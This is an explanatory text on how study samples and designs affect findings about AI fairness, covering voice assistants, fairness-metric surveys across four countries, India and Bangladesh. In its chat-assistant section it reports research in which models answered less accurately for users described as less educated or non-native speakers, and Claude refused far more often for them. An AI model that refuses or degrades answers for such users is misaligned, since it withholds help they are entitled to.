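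A sample of travellers could give misleading results about a translation app. Suppose the app translates restaurant orders well and rental contracts badly. Tourists who test it by ordering dinner will find few mistakes. An immigrant who uses it to read a lease may agree to something she did not intend, and she cannot easily check the translation. Adding immigrants to the test would not reveal the problem with leases if the researchers asked them only to order dinner.

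The problem may have arisen because the app's developers trained it on too few contracts. The test missed the problem because of who took part and what they had to do.

### Chat assistants

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT use large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text. Developers then tune the models using people's ratings of the models' answers, so the raters' judgements can also affect how well an assistant serves others.

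In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 with imaginary users instead of recruiting real ones. They put a short biography of the user before each multiple-choice question, varying the user's English proficiency, education and country. Of the questions, 817 were about common misconceptions and 1,000 came from science exams.

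On the questions about misconceptions, all three models were significantly less accurate when the biography described someone with little education or a non-native speaker of English. On the science questions, GPT-4 was slightly but not significantly less accurate for less educated users. Claude refused to answer almost 11% of questions from less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. GPT-4 almost never refused.

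Country mattered less than the researchers expected. When the biographies described highly educated users, GPT-4 and Llama 3 each performed about equally well for people from the United States, Iran and China, but Claude did worse for Iranians. Performance generally fell when the biographies described people with little education.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that human raters may have caused some of the problem by rewarding answers that confirmed their mistaken beliefs, but they did not test this. They also acknowledge that people seldom introduce themselves to an assistant this way and that the biographies, many of them written by a language model, may exaggerate the results. The experiment shows that the models reacted to descriptions of users, but it is weaker evidence about how often real users got worse answers.

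Later studies changed the wording of the question instead. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) compared questions in standard American English with versions in other dialects. Among questions that a model had answered correctly in the standard version, accuracy fell by 5 to 20 percentage points in Singaporean and African American English, depending on the model and the test. This way of choosing questions exaggerates the gap, because accuracy starts at 100% and any answers that change by chance can only lower it.

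Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, tested 34 downloadable models on writing tasks. They used one language model to translate real Chinese requests into English of varying quality, and another to score the answers from 1 to 5. An answer's score rose by 0.04 to 0.14 points for each point that an aspect of the request improved on a scale from 1 to 4. Making a model ten times larger raised the score by about 0.21 points.

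The models did not generally copy spelling and grammar mistakes into their answers. "Content", which includes how fully the writer develops an idea, was among the aspects with the largest effects. Some of the weaker requests may therefore have received worse answers because they contained less information, not because the English was poor. The automatic scores correlated only moderately with human ones (0.55).

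None of these three studies tested the leading commercial assistants of late 2026, so they cannot show whether the gaps in GPT-4 and Claude Opus have narrowed in later models from the same companies.

### What a claim of equal performance must report

Developers often publish too little for anyone to check such a claim. Metzger and colleagues examined the technical reports for ten families of speech recognition systems and found that only 12 of 61 evaluations accounted for different accents. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares AI incidents with companies' disclosures. It classes the 2020 speech gap as a risk that the five companies did not disclose before or after its discovery.

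To claim that the voice assistant works equally well for different people, its developers first need to name the groups they compared. The names should be specific. "African accents", for example, would combine Kenyan speakers with West African speakers, for whom the error rate may be two or three times as high.

They also need to give the number of people in each group, as well as the number of recordings. The 2,141 clips from Black speakers in the 2020 test came from 73 people. The published standard error of 0.4 percentage points is about what one would expect if every clip had come from a different person. Clips from the same person tend to be similar, so the real uncertainty was greater, but not nearly large enough to explain the 16-point gap.

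Error rates should be measured separately for each group. Meta tested one of its models on a large collection of recordings in many languages, but minority English accents made up so little of it that the average showed almost nothing about them. The measure should also reflect how much each error matters to users. Mojarad and Tang found that shortened consonants mainly affected the word in which they occurred and had little effect on the overall error rate, but if that word is the name of a medicine, the mistake may matter more than all the others.

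Satisfaction ratings are a poor substitute for counting errors. Van Berkel and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants evaluated a device 2.5 times as favourably when they thought the interviewer had developed it, and five times as favourably when the interviewer was also a foreigner who needed a translator. A team that tests its product abroad could therefore receive excellent ratings even if the product works badly.

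Records of everyday use can be misleading too. Mojarad and Tang describe *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues, 2021), in which African Americans changed how they spoke so that devices would recognise them. Error rates from recordings of this changed speech would understate how badly a system handles their usual speech.

Finally, the developers should give a confidence interval for the difference between groups and say in advance how large a difference would matter, because a small study can easily miss a real gap. Suppose they decide users would not notice a difference of less than three percentage points. They find error rates of 6% for Glaswegians and 5% for Londoners, and a 95% interval of −0.5 to 2.5 points for the difference. They can then claim roughly equal performance for those two groups on the commands they tested. If the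 interval extended to eight points, they could say only that they had not found a difference.

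## How judgements of fairness vary with who is asked

Estimates of perceived fairness, unlike error rates, are based entirely on people's answers, so they can change with who is asked, how well respondents understand the question and which options the researchers offer.

### A survey in four countries

An employer usually cannot satisfy all four group fairness metrics at once and has to choose between them. In *Public Perceptions of Fairness Metrics Across Borders*, Sasaki, Tokuno and colleagues (2024) asked 1,000 people in each of China, France, Japan and the United States to make that choice. A marketing company recruited the participants from its registered members and matched each sample to the country's population on age and gender, but not education.

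Respondents read a plain-language explanation of each metric, answered eight comprehension questions and then considered three scenarios. In the first, a sales company is hiring, and far more men than women have applied. In the second, a teacher is awarding a prize for art projects, and some pupils have artist parents who may have helped. In the third, a manager is choosing male and female sales staff for mid-year awards. For each scenario, respondents rated all four metrics and then picked one of them or "a different rule".

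Country influenced respondents' choice of fairness metric more than any other characteristic the team recorded. French respondents favoured quantitative parity, which requires equal numbers from each group. Japanese and American respondents most often chose equal opportunity, which requires qualified people from each group to be selected at the same rate. Chinese respondents chose equalised odds most often overall, but their top choice changed with the scenario.

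Japanese answers were closer to American answers than French answers were, although Sasaki and colleagues had expected China to resemble Japan and France to resemble the United States. Pooling the French and American answers as "Western" would have hidden a clear difference. Answers also differed more between people of the same faith in different countries than between believers and non-believers in the same country.

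Respondents from different countries disagreed less when they rated the metrics one at a time. In all four countries, they accepted most of the metrics as appropriate. Those in China, Japan and the United States rated quantitative parity slightly lower than the others, while French respondents rated all four metrics about equally. The differences between countries therefore come mainly from making people choose a single metric.

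Many people also changed their choice between scenarios, so the answers were not fixed convictions. Only 30% of American and 40% of Japanese respondents picked the same option all three times, with China and France in between. The answers were still far from random, since someone choosing at random from five options would pick the same one all three times only 4% of the time.

### How the options shape the answer

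In the art scenario, many Japanese respondents chose "a different rule". The team concluded from their comments that these respondents objected to considering the parents' profession at all. They could not express this view by choosing one of the four metrics, because all four compare groups.

Participants who are offered more metrics favour different ones. In *I think this is fair* (2025), participants could use one or more of eight metrics or define their own. They chose counterfactual fairness 31 times, a rule of their own 28 times and equal opportunity 20 times. Counterfactual fairness requires that a person would have received the same decision if they had belonged to another group. It was not among the four metrics in the international survey.

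Judgements of fairness also vary with the scenario and the method. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, describes an American experiment on predicting crime and skin cancer in which demographic parity came closest to people's idea of fairness. Sasaki and colleagues cite interviews with 12 Americans about child maltreatment, in which participants slightly favoured equalised odds. The Americans in their own survey favoured a third criterion. A difference between two countries is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers used the same scenarios and options in both.

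### What the comprehension checks may have done

Sasaki and colleagues analysed only the people who answered at least four of the eight comprehension questions correctly. This removed about half of the Chinese and Japanese respondents and about three-quarters of the French and American ones.

Some of the people who passed were probably guessing. Each question had four possible answers, so the chance of getting at least four right by luck is

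P(X ≥ 4) = 1 − Σ C(8, *k*) × 0.25ᵏ × 0.75⁸⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.114

where the sum runs over *k* = 0 to 3, and C(8, *k*) is the number of ways to get *k* questions right out of eight. As a rough model, suppose everyone either understood enough to pass or guessed every answer. If U people out of 1,000 understood, the number who pass is U + 0.114 × (1,000 − U). In France, 241 people passed, which gives U ≈ 144 and leaves about 97 lucky guessers.

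| | China | France | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had a bachelor's degree or more, before the filter | 69% | 42% | 27% | 30% |
| Passed the filter, out of 1,000 | 512 | 241 | 496 | 284 |
| Estimated share of those who passed by guessing | 12% | 40% | 13% | 32% |

The team raises the possibility that French respondents chose quantitative parity carelessly, because it came first on the list. The estimates suggest that there was enough guessing in the French data for this to matter. But there was nearly as much in the American data, and Americans did not choose quantitative parity most often from the same list. Carelessness is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. The filter would also have excluded anyone who always ticked the first answer, in the order printed in the questionnaire, because they would have got only three questions right.

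Another of the team's explanations is that quantitative parity is the easiest metric to understand. The filter cannot rule this out, because it had two questions on each metric and a person could pass by understanding only the two simplest of the four metrics. The team also points to affirmative action, which it says is common in France and has a similar aim, but it did not test this explanation.

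The filter makes the national samples less comparable because it kept the better-informed half of the Chinese respondents but only the better-informed quarter of the French. This could have strengthened or weakened the French result. In the job scenarios, respondents who had not finished high school often chose quantitative parity, as did those with some further education but no bachelor's degree. If people who understood less shared that tendency, the stricter selection in France would have reduced support for quantitative parity there, and the true contrast would be larger.

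Schooling does not explain who passed either. Japan had the fewest graduates and almost the highest pass rate, while France had more graduates than the United States but a lower pass rate. Differences in attention, in the company's panels or in translation may have contributed to the gaps between countries. In the printed English questionnaire, the definition of demographic parity mistakenly repeats the one for quantitative parity. This could have misled American participants, although the worked example beneath the definition is correct.

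The survey cannot show what French people in general prefer. Suppose half of the 241 respondents who passed the filter, about 120 people, chose quantitative parity. Support among all 1,000 respondents would be 12% if none of the other 759 chose it and 88% if all of them did. Sasaki and colleagues removed the 759 after collecting their answers, so they could narrow this range by publishing the results with and without the filter.

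### Who understands a fairness rule

Excluding participants who fail a comprehension test removes noise, but it also skews the sample by education and opinion, because understanding is correlated with both. Saha and colleagues gave each of 349 Americans one fairness rule for hiring and tested how well they could apply it. The average score was 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone guessing would not have scored much lower, because most questions had only two possible answers.

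Graduates scored 0.14 higher than people who had not finished high school. A high-school diploma on its own made no difference.

Participants' scores depended almost as much on how a rule was worded as on whether they had a degree. One version of equal opportunity described the rule in terms of qualified applicants who did *not* get an offer, and scores for it were 0.11 lower than for demographic parity. That version is mathematically the same as requiring equal selection rates among the qualified, because if 60% of qualified applicants in each group get an offer, 40% in each group do not. Several participants wrote that they could not see why a company would turn down qualified people at all.

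People who understood their rule better tended to like it less. The correlation in the main study was only −0.11, so comprehension accounted for about 1% of the variation in liking. The difference was clearer in a smaller first study of 147 people, where those who disagreed with the rule averaged 7.0 out of 9 on the test and those who agreed with it averaged 5.5. *Factors influencing trust in algorithmic decision-making* (2025), a study of 1,921 people in 20 countries, also linked statistical literacy with lower trust in algorithms for some decisions, although trust is not the same as perceived fairness.

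If researchers keep every participant, some of the approval they record will come from people who misunderstood the rule, but removing those who fail the comprehension test excludes many of the less educated people whom automated decisions affect. Asking participants whether they understood does not help, because their confidence was unrelated to their test scores in the main study. A better approach is to improve the explanation until people at every level of schooling can pass, and to report results with and without those who fail.

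### Politics, experience and self-interest

By 2021, researchers had found few consistent links between demographic characteristics and perceived fairness. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 39 studies, of which 23 took place in the United States and only four covered more than one country. Age, gender and education made a difference in a few of the studies. Political views and personal benefit were more promising explanations, though the evidence for each came from only two or three studies.

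The review also shows why separate national studies are hard to compare. Seven of the studies measured fairness with a single question, 16 adapted scales that researchers had written for human decision-makers, and nobody had validated a scale for algorithms. Two studies had conflicting results on whether people who know more about computing find algorithms more or less fair.

Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues (2020) studied differences within one country in *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*. They asked 329 Americans on Prolific about software that helps judges decide whether to release a defendant on bail. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how fair it would be for the software to use each of eight facts about the defendant, including the current charge, juvenile crimes, age and race.

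Political views had the clearest relationship with the answers. With each step from "very liberal" towards "very conservative" on a five-point scale, the average fairness rating rose by 0.24 points, or about one point from end to end. Liberals and conservatives still ranked the eight facts in nearly the same order. Both groups rated the current charge as fairer to use than juvenile crimes, and race as among the least fair.

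The sample had too many liberals, at 51% compared with 33% in a national poll. According to the bias formula, this imbalance would lower the average rating by only about 0.1 points, even if every liberal in the sample and the population were "very liberal" and every conservative "very conservative".

Of the participants, 60.5% had a degree, twice the national share, but education was not significantly related to the ratings. This gives some reassurance about samples that over-represent graduates, but only for this question. People may not need much schooling to judge whether a court should consider someone's race, but they may need it to compare equal opportunity with equalised odds.

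Ratings of some facts varied with direct experience. People who had attended a bail hearing rated the use of juvenile felonies 0.82 points lower than others did, and the use of juvenile misdemeanours 0.70 points lower. About 48 participants had attended one. An ordinary panel sample would probably have contained fewer, because the team deliberately recruited people who had been to prison, served on a jury or been victims of crime. The study cannot show that attending a hearing changed anyone's mind, since people who attend may already differ from those who do not.

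Work history may have a similar influence. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues cite research in which people who had been unemployed were more likely to support redistributing wealth, and people who had lost a job tended to support broader social policies. These findings don't concern algorithms, but they are a reason to ask participants about past unemployment in studies of hiring or credit.

Self-interest also affects judgements. Starke and colleagues describe an experiment in which people rated an algorithm as fairer when it decided in their favour. The effect was clear among less educated respondents, while the ratings of more educated ones stayed stable. If that pattern holds elsewhere, a study of graduates would underestimate how much people's opinions of an algorithm depend on personal benefit.

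### Cultural scores and country averages

Some researchers try to explain national differences by giving each country a cultural score. *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness* (Nakao, Stumpf and colleagues, 2021) took this approach with 388 Prolific members, 345 of them in Europe. Participants used a tool that showed how a model had decided 300 loan applications. They could mark decisions as fair or unfair and suggest how much weight the model should give to each fact about an applicant.

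The team took its scores from the framework of Geert Hofstede, a social psychologist who rated countries on six dimensions, such as tolerance of uncertainty. It then split participants into high and low groups on each dimension. People from countries that tolerate uncertainty less marked an average of 7.4 decisions as unfair, compared with 4.5 for the other group.

The two groups differed in this sample, but the cause is unclear. Everyone from Portugal received Portugal's score, whatever their own attitude to uncertainty, and Hofstede warned against using his survey to score individuals. Banking practices, incomes or anything else that varies between the countries might explain the difference. Having 388 participants does not solve this, because the scores vary only from country to country. The team also compared high and low groups on six dimensions and three measures, and five of the 18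 comparisons were significant.

The loan model accepted foreigners at 0.718 times the rate for citizens. Under a common American standard, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of discrimination. When Nakao and colleagues pooled everyone's suggested changes, the ratio rose to 0.814. But of the 230 people who suggested changes, half would have raised the ratio if their changes had been applied alone, to an average of 0.91, and half would have lowered it, to an average of 0.63. Each cultural group's changes raised it, to between 0.79 and 0.89.

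Averages vary less than individuals, so these figures are not a fair comparison of culture and personality. They do show that people with the same cultural score could have opposite effects on the model.

The largest comparison of countries is about a different kind of fairness. In *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), Awad and colleagues used an online game to collect nearly 40 million answers from 233 countries and territories about who should die when a self-driving car cannot avoid killing someone. Countries fell into three broad clusters based on players' preferences. The players were volunteers who had found the website, so the sample, despite its size, did not represent their countries.

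A more basic objection is that the dilemmas are a poor guide to how people would judge deployed systems. Players chose between two certain outcomes and had no chance to brake earlier. A real car has to act on uncertain estimates, and its designers can reduce the risk to everyone. A loan model makes thousands of ordinary decisions, and the main questions are who gets credit and on what evidence. The experiment shows that people in different countries resolve a forced trade-off differently, but not that they would disagree about whether a particular car or loan model is fair.

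### Variation between and within countries

*The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (Carroll, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares the influence of country with that of the situation. The team recruited 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia. Each participant imagined a medical, financial or educational setting and chose between two AI systems 11 times. The team described each system by four ethical principles, such as privacy or fairness, and used the choices to estimate how much weight participants gave each of 11 principles.

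Fairness came second overall, after privacy. Its weight was 0.18 on a scale where solidarity, the least valued principle, is 0. In the team's model, a system that offers fairness where its otherwise identical rival offers solidarity wins with probability

1 ÷ (1 + e^−0.18) ≈ 54%

compared with 50% for two identical systems. The weight was 0.14 in China and 0.22 in Germany, which correspond to about 53% and 56%. The setting made a larger difference. Fairness was the most valued principle in finance, with a probability of about 57%, but the figure was only about 53% in education.

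Chinese participants gave most principles a low weight, but they weighted fairness above privacy, transparency and trust, so the low weights do not show that they cared little about fairness. In this kind of model, low weights can also mean that people chose less consistently. The Chinese participants came from a different online panel and were on average almost ten years younger than the Americans, so differences between the two groups could reflect age or recruitment as well as country.

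Carroll and colleagues also sorted people into four groups by their choices, regardless of where they lived. The largest group, 47% of participants, showed no particular preference except for responsibility. The four groups described the data better than a model with separate weights for each country and setting, even after a penalty for complexity. This comparison somewhat favours the groups, because the method builds them to fit the choices, but it still shows that each national average combines people with very different priorities.

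A simple calculation shows how countries can differ while most disagreement remains within them. Suppose 40% of people in one country and 60% in another consider a lending rule fair, and the countries are the same size. For a yes-or-no answer with share *p*, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*):

- Total variance: 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25
- Average variance within the countries: 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24
- Variance between the countries: 0.25 − 0.24 = 0.01

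Only 4% of the variation in opinion is between the countries, so knowing where someone lives would barely help to predict their opinion. However, a majority supports the rule in one country but not in the other. A bank that wants to know whether most of its customers approve needs to survey both countries. If it wants to understand why people object, it will learn more from the differences within each country.

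Sasaki and colleagues found that country had the strongest influence on the choice of metric, but they did not measure every likely influence. They recorded age, gender, religion, education, work experience and, outside France, ethnicity. They did not ask whether respondents had been through the kind of decision they were judging, or about politics, which was the strongest predictor of Americans' opinions on bail. Country may still matter more than either, but no study has measured all three with the same questions.

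Adding countries to fairness research would still leave samples narrow if studies did not recruit widely within each country. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) reports a bilingual survey in Bangladesh, but most respondents were university students, so it adds little variety in education.

### Why a majority cannot settle what is fair

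Even if a bank could survey a perfectly representative sample of its customers, and everyone understood the question, it would learn only what its customers consider fair, which may differ from what is fair.

Suppose 90% of a bank's customers are citizens and 10% are foreigners, and its lending rule puts foreigners at a disadvantage. If 60% of citizens and 10% of foreigners call the rule fair, overall approval is 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 10 = 55%. The bank could truthfully report majority support, although nine in ten of the people the rule harms do not call it fair. Better sampling would not change this, because the 55% is correct. Such a result is quite plausible, since people tend to rate an algorithm as fairer when it favours them.

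Recruiting more foreigners would give a more precise estimate of their views, but the bank would still have to decide how much weight to give those views. Counting each person equally lets the majority outvote the people who are harmed. Giving the affected group a veto is a problem too, because its members can be mistaken or self-interested. Choosing between these arrangements is itself a judgement about fairness, so the bank cannot settle it with the survey.

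Opinions can also change with information. Starke and colleagues describe a study in which most people opposed using race and gender to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Support rose substantially once the researchers explained that including these attributes could lead to better outcomes for minorities. Both answers were sincere, so preferring the second requires an argument that informed opinions count for more.

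The same difficulty appears when researchers grade public opinion against a metric. Nakao and colleagues treat feedback as good if it moves foreigners' acceptance rate closer to citizens'. By that standard, half of the people who suggested changes made the model worse. But the standard is a form of demographic parity, and many people in the four-country survey chose a different metric. The team acknowledges that it may not be the right standard. Someone who thinks a lender should consider only the ability to repay could reject it without being biased against foreigners.

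People's opinions still matter. Nakao and colleagues argue for tools like theirs because machine-learning experts and data scientists now control the design of algorithms. They think users should contribute but not be the only judges. People who have been through a decision may also notice a harm that its designers missed. One rejected applicant's objection can be correct even if 99% of customers disagree. To assess it, the bank has to ask whether the harm is real and whether it can justify the rule to the person harmed.

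## Groups and harms that study designs leave out

Wider recruitment does not change a study's questions, categories and measures, which researchers mostly developed in Western countries. In the four-country survey by Sasaki and colleagues, respondents judged rules for treating men and women, and pupils with and without artist parents. Adding a perfectly recruited sample of 1,000 people in India would have taught the team little about caste, the ranked social groups into which many Indians are born, because no scenario mentioned it.

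### The case of India

Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues (2021), in *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond*, argue that standard methods for assessing fairness often fit India badly. They interviewed 36 experts by video and analysed news reports, policy documents and systems already in use. Eleven experts came from computer science, nine from activism and six from law and public policy. All had spent 10 to 30 years working with marginalised communities or on social justice. Twenty-four lived in India and most of the others in the United States.

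The interviews were in English, which only about 10% of Indians understand, according to the same article. The respondents were therefore highly educated and spoke largely about other people's experiences. Interviewing them is a reasonable way to find problems researchers have overlooked, but it cannot show how common those problems are.

The team used the interviews and published statistics to compile a list of groups that a fairness study in India might need to consider. The table shows part of this list. Dalits are the people the caste system ranks lowest, and Adivasis are Indigenous peoples.

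| Characteristic | Share of population | What may reveal it | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caste | 17% Dalit, 8% Adivasi, 40% other disadvantaged castes | Surname, occupation, neighbourhood | Less accurate face recognition |
| Religion | 80% Hindu, 14% Muslim, 6% other | Name, clothing, spending | False inferences from appearance or lifestyle |
| Class | 30% below the poverty line | Language, type of phone | Models that suit middle-class users |
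| Ethnicity | 4% from the north-east | Facial features, mother tongue | Less accurate face recognition |
| Gender identity and sexuality | No official figures | Name, declared gender | Face recognition that exposes people |

The list also includes gender and disability, so it overlaps with Western lists. But the same information can mean different things in different places. American postcodes often indicate race because of past segregation, whereas many Indian postcodes contain both slums and expensive houses. One respondent said that even within India, a motorbike is a nuisance in Mumbai but a sign of wealth in a village.

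Testing for caste bias is also hard. Researchers in the United States can use large public datasets of names to estimate who belongs to which group, but Sambasivan and colleagues know of no equivalent for India. A company could ask users for their caste, but recording the answers might itself expose them to discrimination.

### Data that do not match people

Most group fairness metrics rely on each record describing one person and identifying that person's group correctly. Sambasivan and colleagues give several reasons why records in India may not do this. Women often borrow phones, so one account may contain the activity of several people. In door-to-door surveys, the male head of a household may answer for a woman, and the interviewer records his answers as hers.

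One respondent had found that many women borrowed in the names of male relatives because they expected lenders to be biased against women. Suppose a lending app approves 80% of applications in men's names and 50% of those in women's names. If 100 women apply, 40 of them in a male relative's name, the company records a 50% approval rate for women, but 62 of the 100 get a loan (40 × 0.8 + 60 × 0.5). If all 62 repay, the company's data will count 32 of those loans as evidence that men are reliable borrowers.

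Adding local data does not necessarily solve such problems. A face recognition service used by police in eight Indian states retrained a Western model on photographs of Indian film stars. The stars were overwhelmingly fair-skinned and able-bodied, so the new data still left out much of the population.

### Harms that accuracy tests miss

A system can harm a group of people without making more mistakes about them than about others. In cities such as Panchkula and Nagpur, Dalit sanitation workers had to wear trackers with cameras, microphones and GPS. Some women avoided using the toilet at work because they feared the camera would record them. This would still happen if the trackers were equally accurate for every worker.

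Products can also harm people who do not use them. Several respondents worried about safety apps in which users mark areas as dangerous. They thought middle-class users tended to mark Dalit, Muslim and poor neighbourhoods, which could lead the police to patrol those areas more heavily. A satisfaction survey of the app's users would miss residents of those neighbourhoods who do not use it.

People may also have no way to complain or appeal. One respondent described a blind passenger who needed to pay for a ride electronically. The driver insisted on cash and left, and the passenger had no way to report it. The benefit of an explanation can also depend on an appeals process. If a bank finds that an explanation helps customers get wrong decisions reversed, that is partly because it has staff who will reverse them. In a country where nobody answers complaints, customers might understand the explanation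 equally well but get no benefit from it.

Sambasivan and colleagues argue that face recognition failures in the United States led to bans and moratoria partly because researchers could test the systems, journalists publicised the results and companies responded to some of the criticism. Their respondents said that Indian researchers often could not obtain even a system's outputs and that technology journalists concentrated on product launches and investment. Publishing a fairness metric is less useful where few people can check it or act on it.

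A study's choice of metrics can also leave out fairness rules. Nearly all the respondents brought up reservations, the constitutional quotas that set aside places for disadvantaged groups. Depending on the policy, these can cover 30% to 80% of places. Quantitative parity between two groups gives each group 50%, but a reservation can set a different share. A survey that offered Indians only the four metrics from the international survey would omit reservations, which many of them know from university admissions.

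The interviews give good reason to look for a gap in error rates between castes, but they do not show how large any gap is, because the team did not measure any system's error rate by caste.

### Phones with more than one user

Smartphone designers usually assume that each phone belongs to one person, who can keep others out with a lock. Research summarised by Septiandri and colleagues found that this assumption can fail in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, where refusing to lend someone a phone may be socially unacceptable and women in particular may not be free to refuse.

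A lock does little for a woman who has to unlock her phone and hand it over. Private browsing or an easy way to delete parts of her history may help her more, because she can then lend the phone without revealing everything on it.

A typical user study could easily miss that some South Asian women share their phones with relatives and may be unable to refuse. In a laboratory, each participant gets a phone and uses it alone. In a survey, a woman who says she locks her phone would count as protected, even if her relatives use it every evening. Recruiting more South Asian women would not reveal the problem unless researchers also asked who else uses the phone and whether the owner can say no.

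### Ride-hailing in Bengaluru and the United States

Research on drivers shows more directly which complaints an imported questionnaire might omit. In *Peer-to-peer in the workplace*, Ahmed, Bidwell and colleagues (2016) studied 66 auto-rickshaw drivers in Bengaluru a few months after the Indian company Ola began offering rickshaw rides through its app. They followed drivers through the working day and interviewed them in Kannada, the state's official language. Thirty of the drivers had no more than a primary education, and people with that level of schooling are almost absent from CHI studies.

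Many of the drivers' problems came from finding the passenger. A request gave only the name of the pickup area, which could be one to five kilometres across. Drivers often had a few seconds to accept before someone else did, and if the passenger turned out to be too far away, cancelling could lower their rating. Arranging a pickup often took three or four phone calls. Drivers had to keep phone credit for these calls, though passengers paid them an extra 10 rupees towards such costs.

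Schooling affected who could use the app. A few drivers had not joined because they had never been to school and thought they could not manage the app. Another could not log in for two weeks because of a mistyped number, which a researcher noticed and corrected. One driver with 35 years' experience, who could not read, believed the app was giving his passengers to newcomers who did not know the roads. The study included no new drivers, so the team could not check this.

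American drivers had some of the same complaints. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2015), in *Working with Machines*, studied how Uber and Lyft drivers responded to software that assigned and evaluated their work. According to Ahmed and colleagues, drivers in both countries distrusted the ratings and the way the apps distributed rides. *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries*, a nine-month study of Uber drivers, concludes that the company's control over information was central to its control over drivers.

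Lee and colleagues describe online forums where American drivers worked out together how the software behaved. Ahmed and colleagues doubt that many rickshaw drivers could organise in this way, since most had little internet access.

A questionnaire based on interviews with American drivers would probably leave out questions about the cost of calls and whether drivers could read the request. If the company sent it through the app, it would also not reach anyone who had been unable to join.

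The contrast partly reflects schooling and type of vehicle rather than nationality. Ahmed and colleagues also recruited through a social enterprise and a drivers' campaign group, whose members may not be typical. They did the fieldwork in 2015, when most drivers still found most of their passengers on the street.

### When a translated question measures something else

Even a relevant question may not work in the same way in two languages. A fairness scale has measurement equivalence if people who hold the same opinion tend to give the same answers, whichever country they live in. Researchers often represent an answer to question *i* as

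xᵢ = νᵢ + λᵢF + error

Here F is how fair the person considers the decision, λᵢ is how strongly the answer changes with F, and νᵢ is the expected answer when F is zero.

Suppose Canadians and Bangladeshis consider a loan decision equally fair, with F = 3 and λ = 1 in both countries. Suppose also that the Bangla word for "fair" implies a slightly higher standard than the English one, so ν is 2 in Canada and 1 in Bangladesh. The average answers are then 5 and 4, and the researchers wrongly conclude that Bangladeshis are more critical of the decision.

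A difference in λ between countries causes another error. If λ is 1 in Canada and 0.5 in Bangladesh, an explanation that raises F by one point in both countries will raise the answers by 1 point in Canada and 0.5 points in Bangladesh. The explanation will look half as effective in Bangladesh, although it worked equally well.

To test for equivalence, researchers ask several questions about the same opinion and fit a statistical model to both countries' answers. They proceed in three steps:

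1. They check that the same questions go together in each country.
2. They require each question's λ to be equal in the two countries. If the model still fits about as well, they can compare how strongly fairness is related to other things, such as schooling.
3. They require each ν to be equal as well. If the fit is still good, they can compare the countries' averages.

If one question fails the test, researchers can drop it or allow it to differ between countries. The test usually needs a few hundred people per country. It also needs several questions, so researchers couldn't run it on the studies that measured perceived fairness with a single question.

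Passing such a test does not prove that the scale is equivalent. If politeness raises everyone's answers to every question by one point in one country, the model will treat the increase as a real difference in opinion. This is one reason Bulbulia warns that these tests cannot remove every measurement bias. Researchers can also ask a few people in each country to explain the questions in their own words, which may reveal a misleading translation that the statistics missed.

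### How the interviewer changes the answer

Participants' politeness towards researchers can have a large effect on their answers. In *"Yours is Better!"*, Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012) interviewed 450 men in Bangalore (now Bengaluru), 250 of them rickshaw drivers and 200 of them students at an elite scientific institute. In the first experiment, an interviewer played the same 21-second video on two identical phones and said one of them used her new video player. She then asked which looked better, or whether they looked the same.

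Only 56 of the 200 men in this experiment correctly answered that the two looked the same. Another 103 preferred the interviewer's phone and 41 preferred the other one, a ratio of about 2.5 to 1. When a foreign interviewer spoke to rickshaw drivers through a translator, 35 preferred her phone and 7 preferred the other, a ratio of 5 to 1. Van Berkel and colleagues cite these figures as increases in participants' evaluations, but they are ratios of the number of people who preferred the interviewer's phone to the number who preferred the other.

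With a local interviewer, the drivers' ratio was 19 to 9. The difference between the two interviewers could have been due to chance in this experiment (p = 0.13). The difference was clearer in a second experiment, where the interviewer's phone showed a visibly worse video.

| Participants | Whose player was the worse one? | Preferred worse video | Preferred better video | Same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
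| Drivers | Nobody's in particular | 4 | 38 | 8 |
| Drivers | Local interviewer's | 18 | 29 | 3 |
| Drivers | Foreign interviewer's | 27 | 19 | 4 |
| Students | Nobody's in particular | 1 | 47 | 2 |
| Students | Foreign interviewer's | 10 | 38 | 2 |

The difference between the foreign and local interviewers was only just significant here (p = 0.049). The foreign interviewer always spoke to drivers with a translator present, so Dell and colleagues could not separate the effect of her status from the translator's. The evidence that people favour the interviewer's product at all is much stronger, and comes partly from highly educated students.

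Participants did not seem to be lying. One student praised the frame rate of the interviewer's player, although the two videos were identical. Detailed reasons are therefore poor evidence that the interviewer did not influence a participant's opinion.

Dell and colleagues recommend that interviewers avoid revealing that they have a stake in the product and that researchers collect facts where possible. For example, a bank testing its explanations of loan decisions could give customers a decision containing a mistake and count how many find it.

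### A questionnaire written for Bangladesh

*A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* is an attempt to start from local situations. Its questionnaire is in Bangla and English and covers five scenarios. In one, two friends request the same ride and see fares of 320 and 250 taka. In another, a chatbot answers a question about family values by emphasising independence and omitting respect for elders and religious tradition. Respondents also say whether higher fares are acceptable during holidays such as Eid, which an American team would be unlikely to think of asking.

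The team planned to recruit 450 to 500 people, at least a quarter of them from rural areas, and to offer paper forms and spoken help to those who needed them. The team was still collecting data when it published the questionnaire, and the mostly student sample fell short of this plan.

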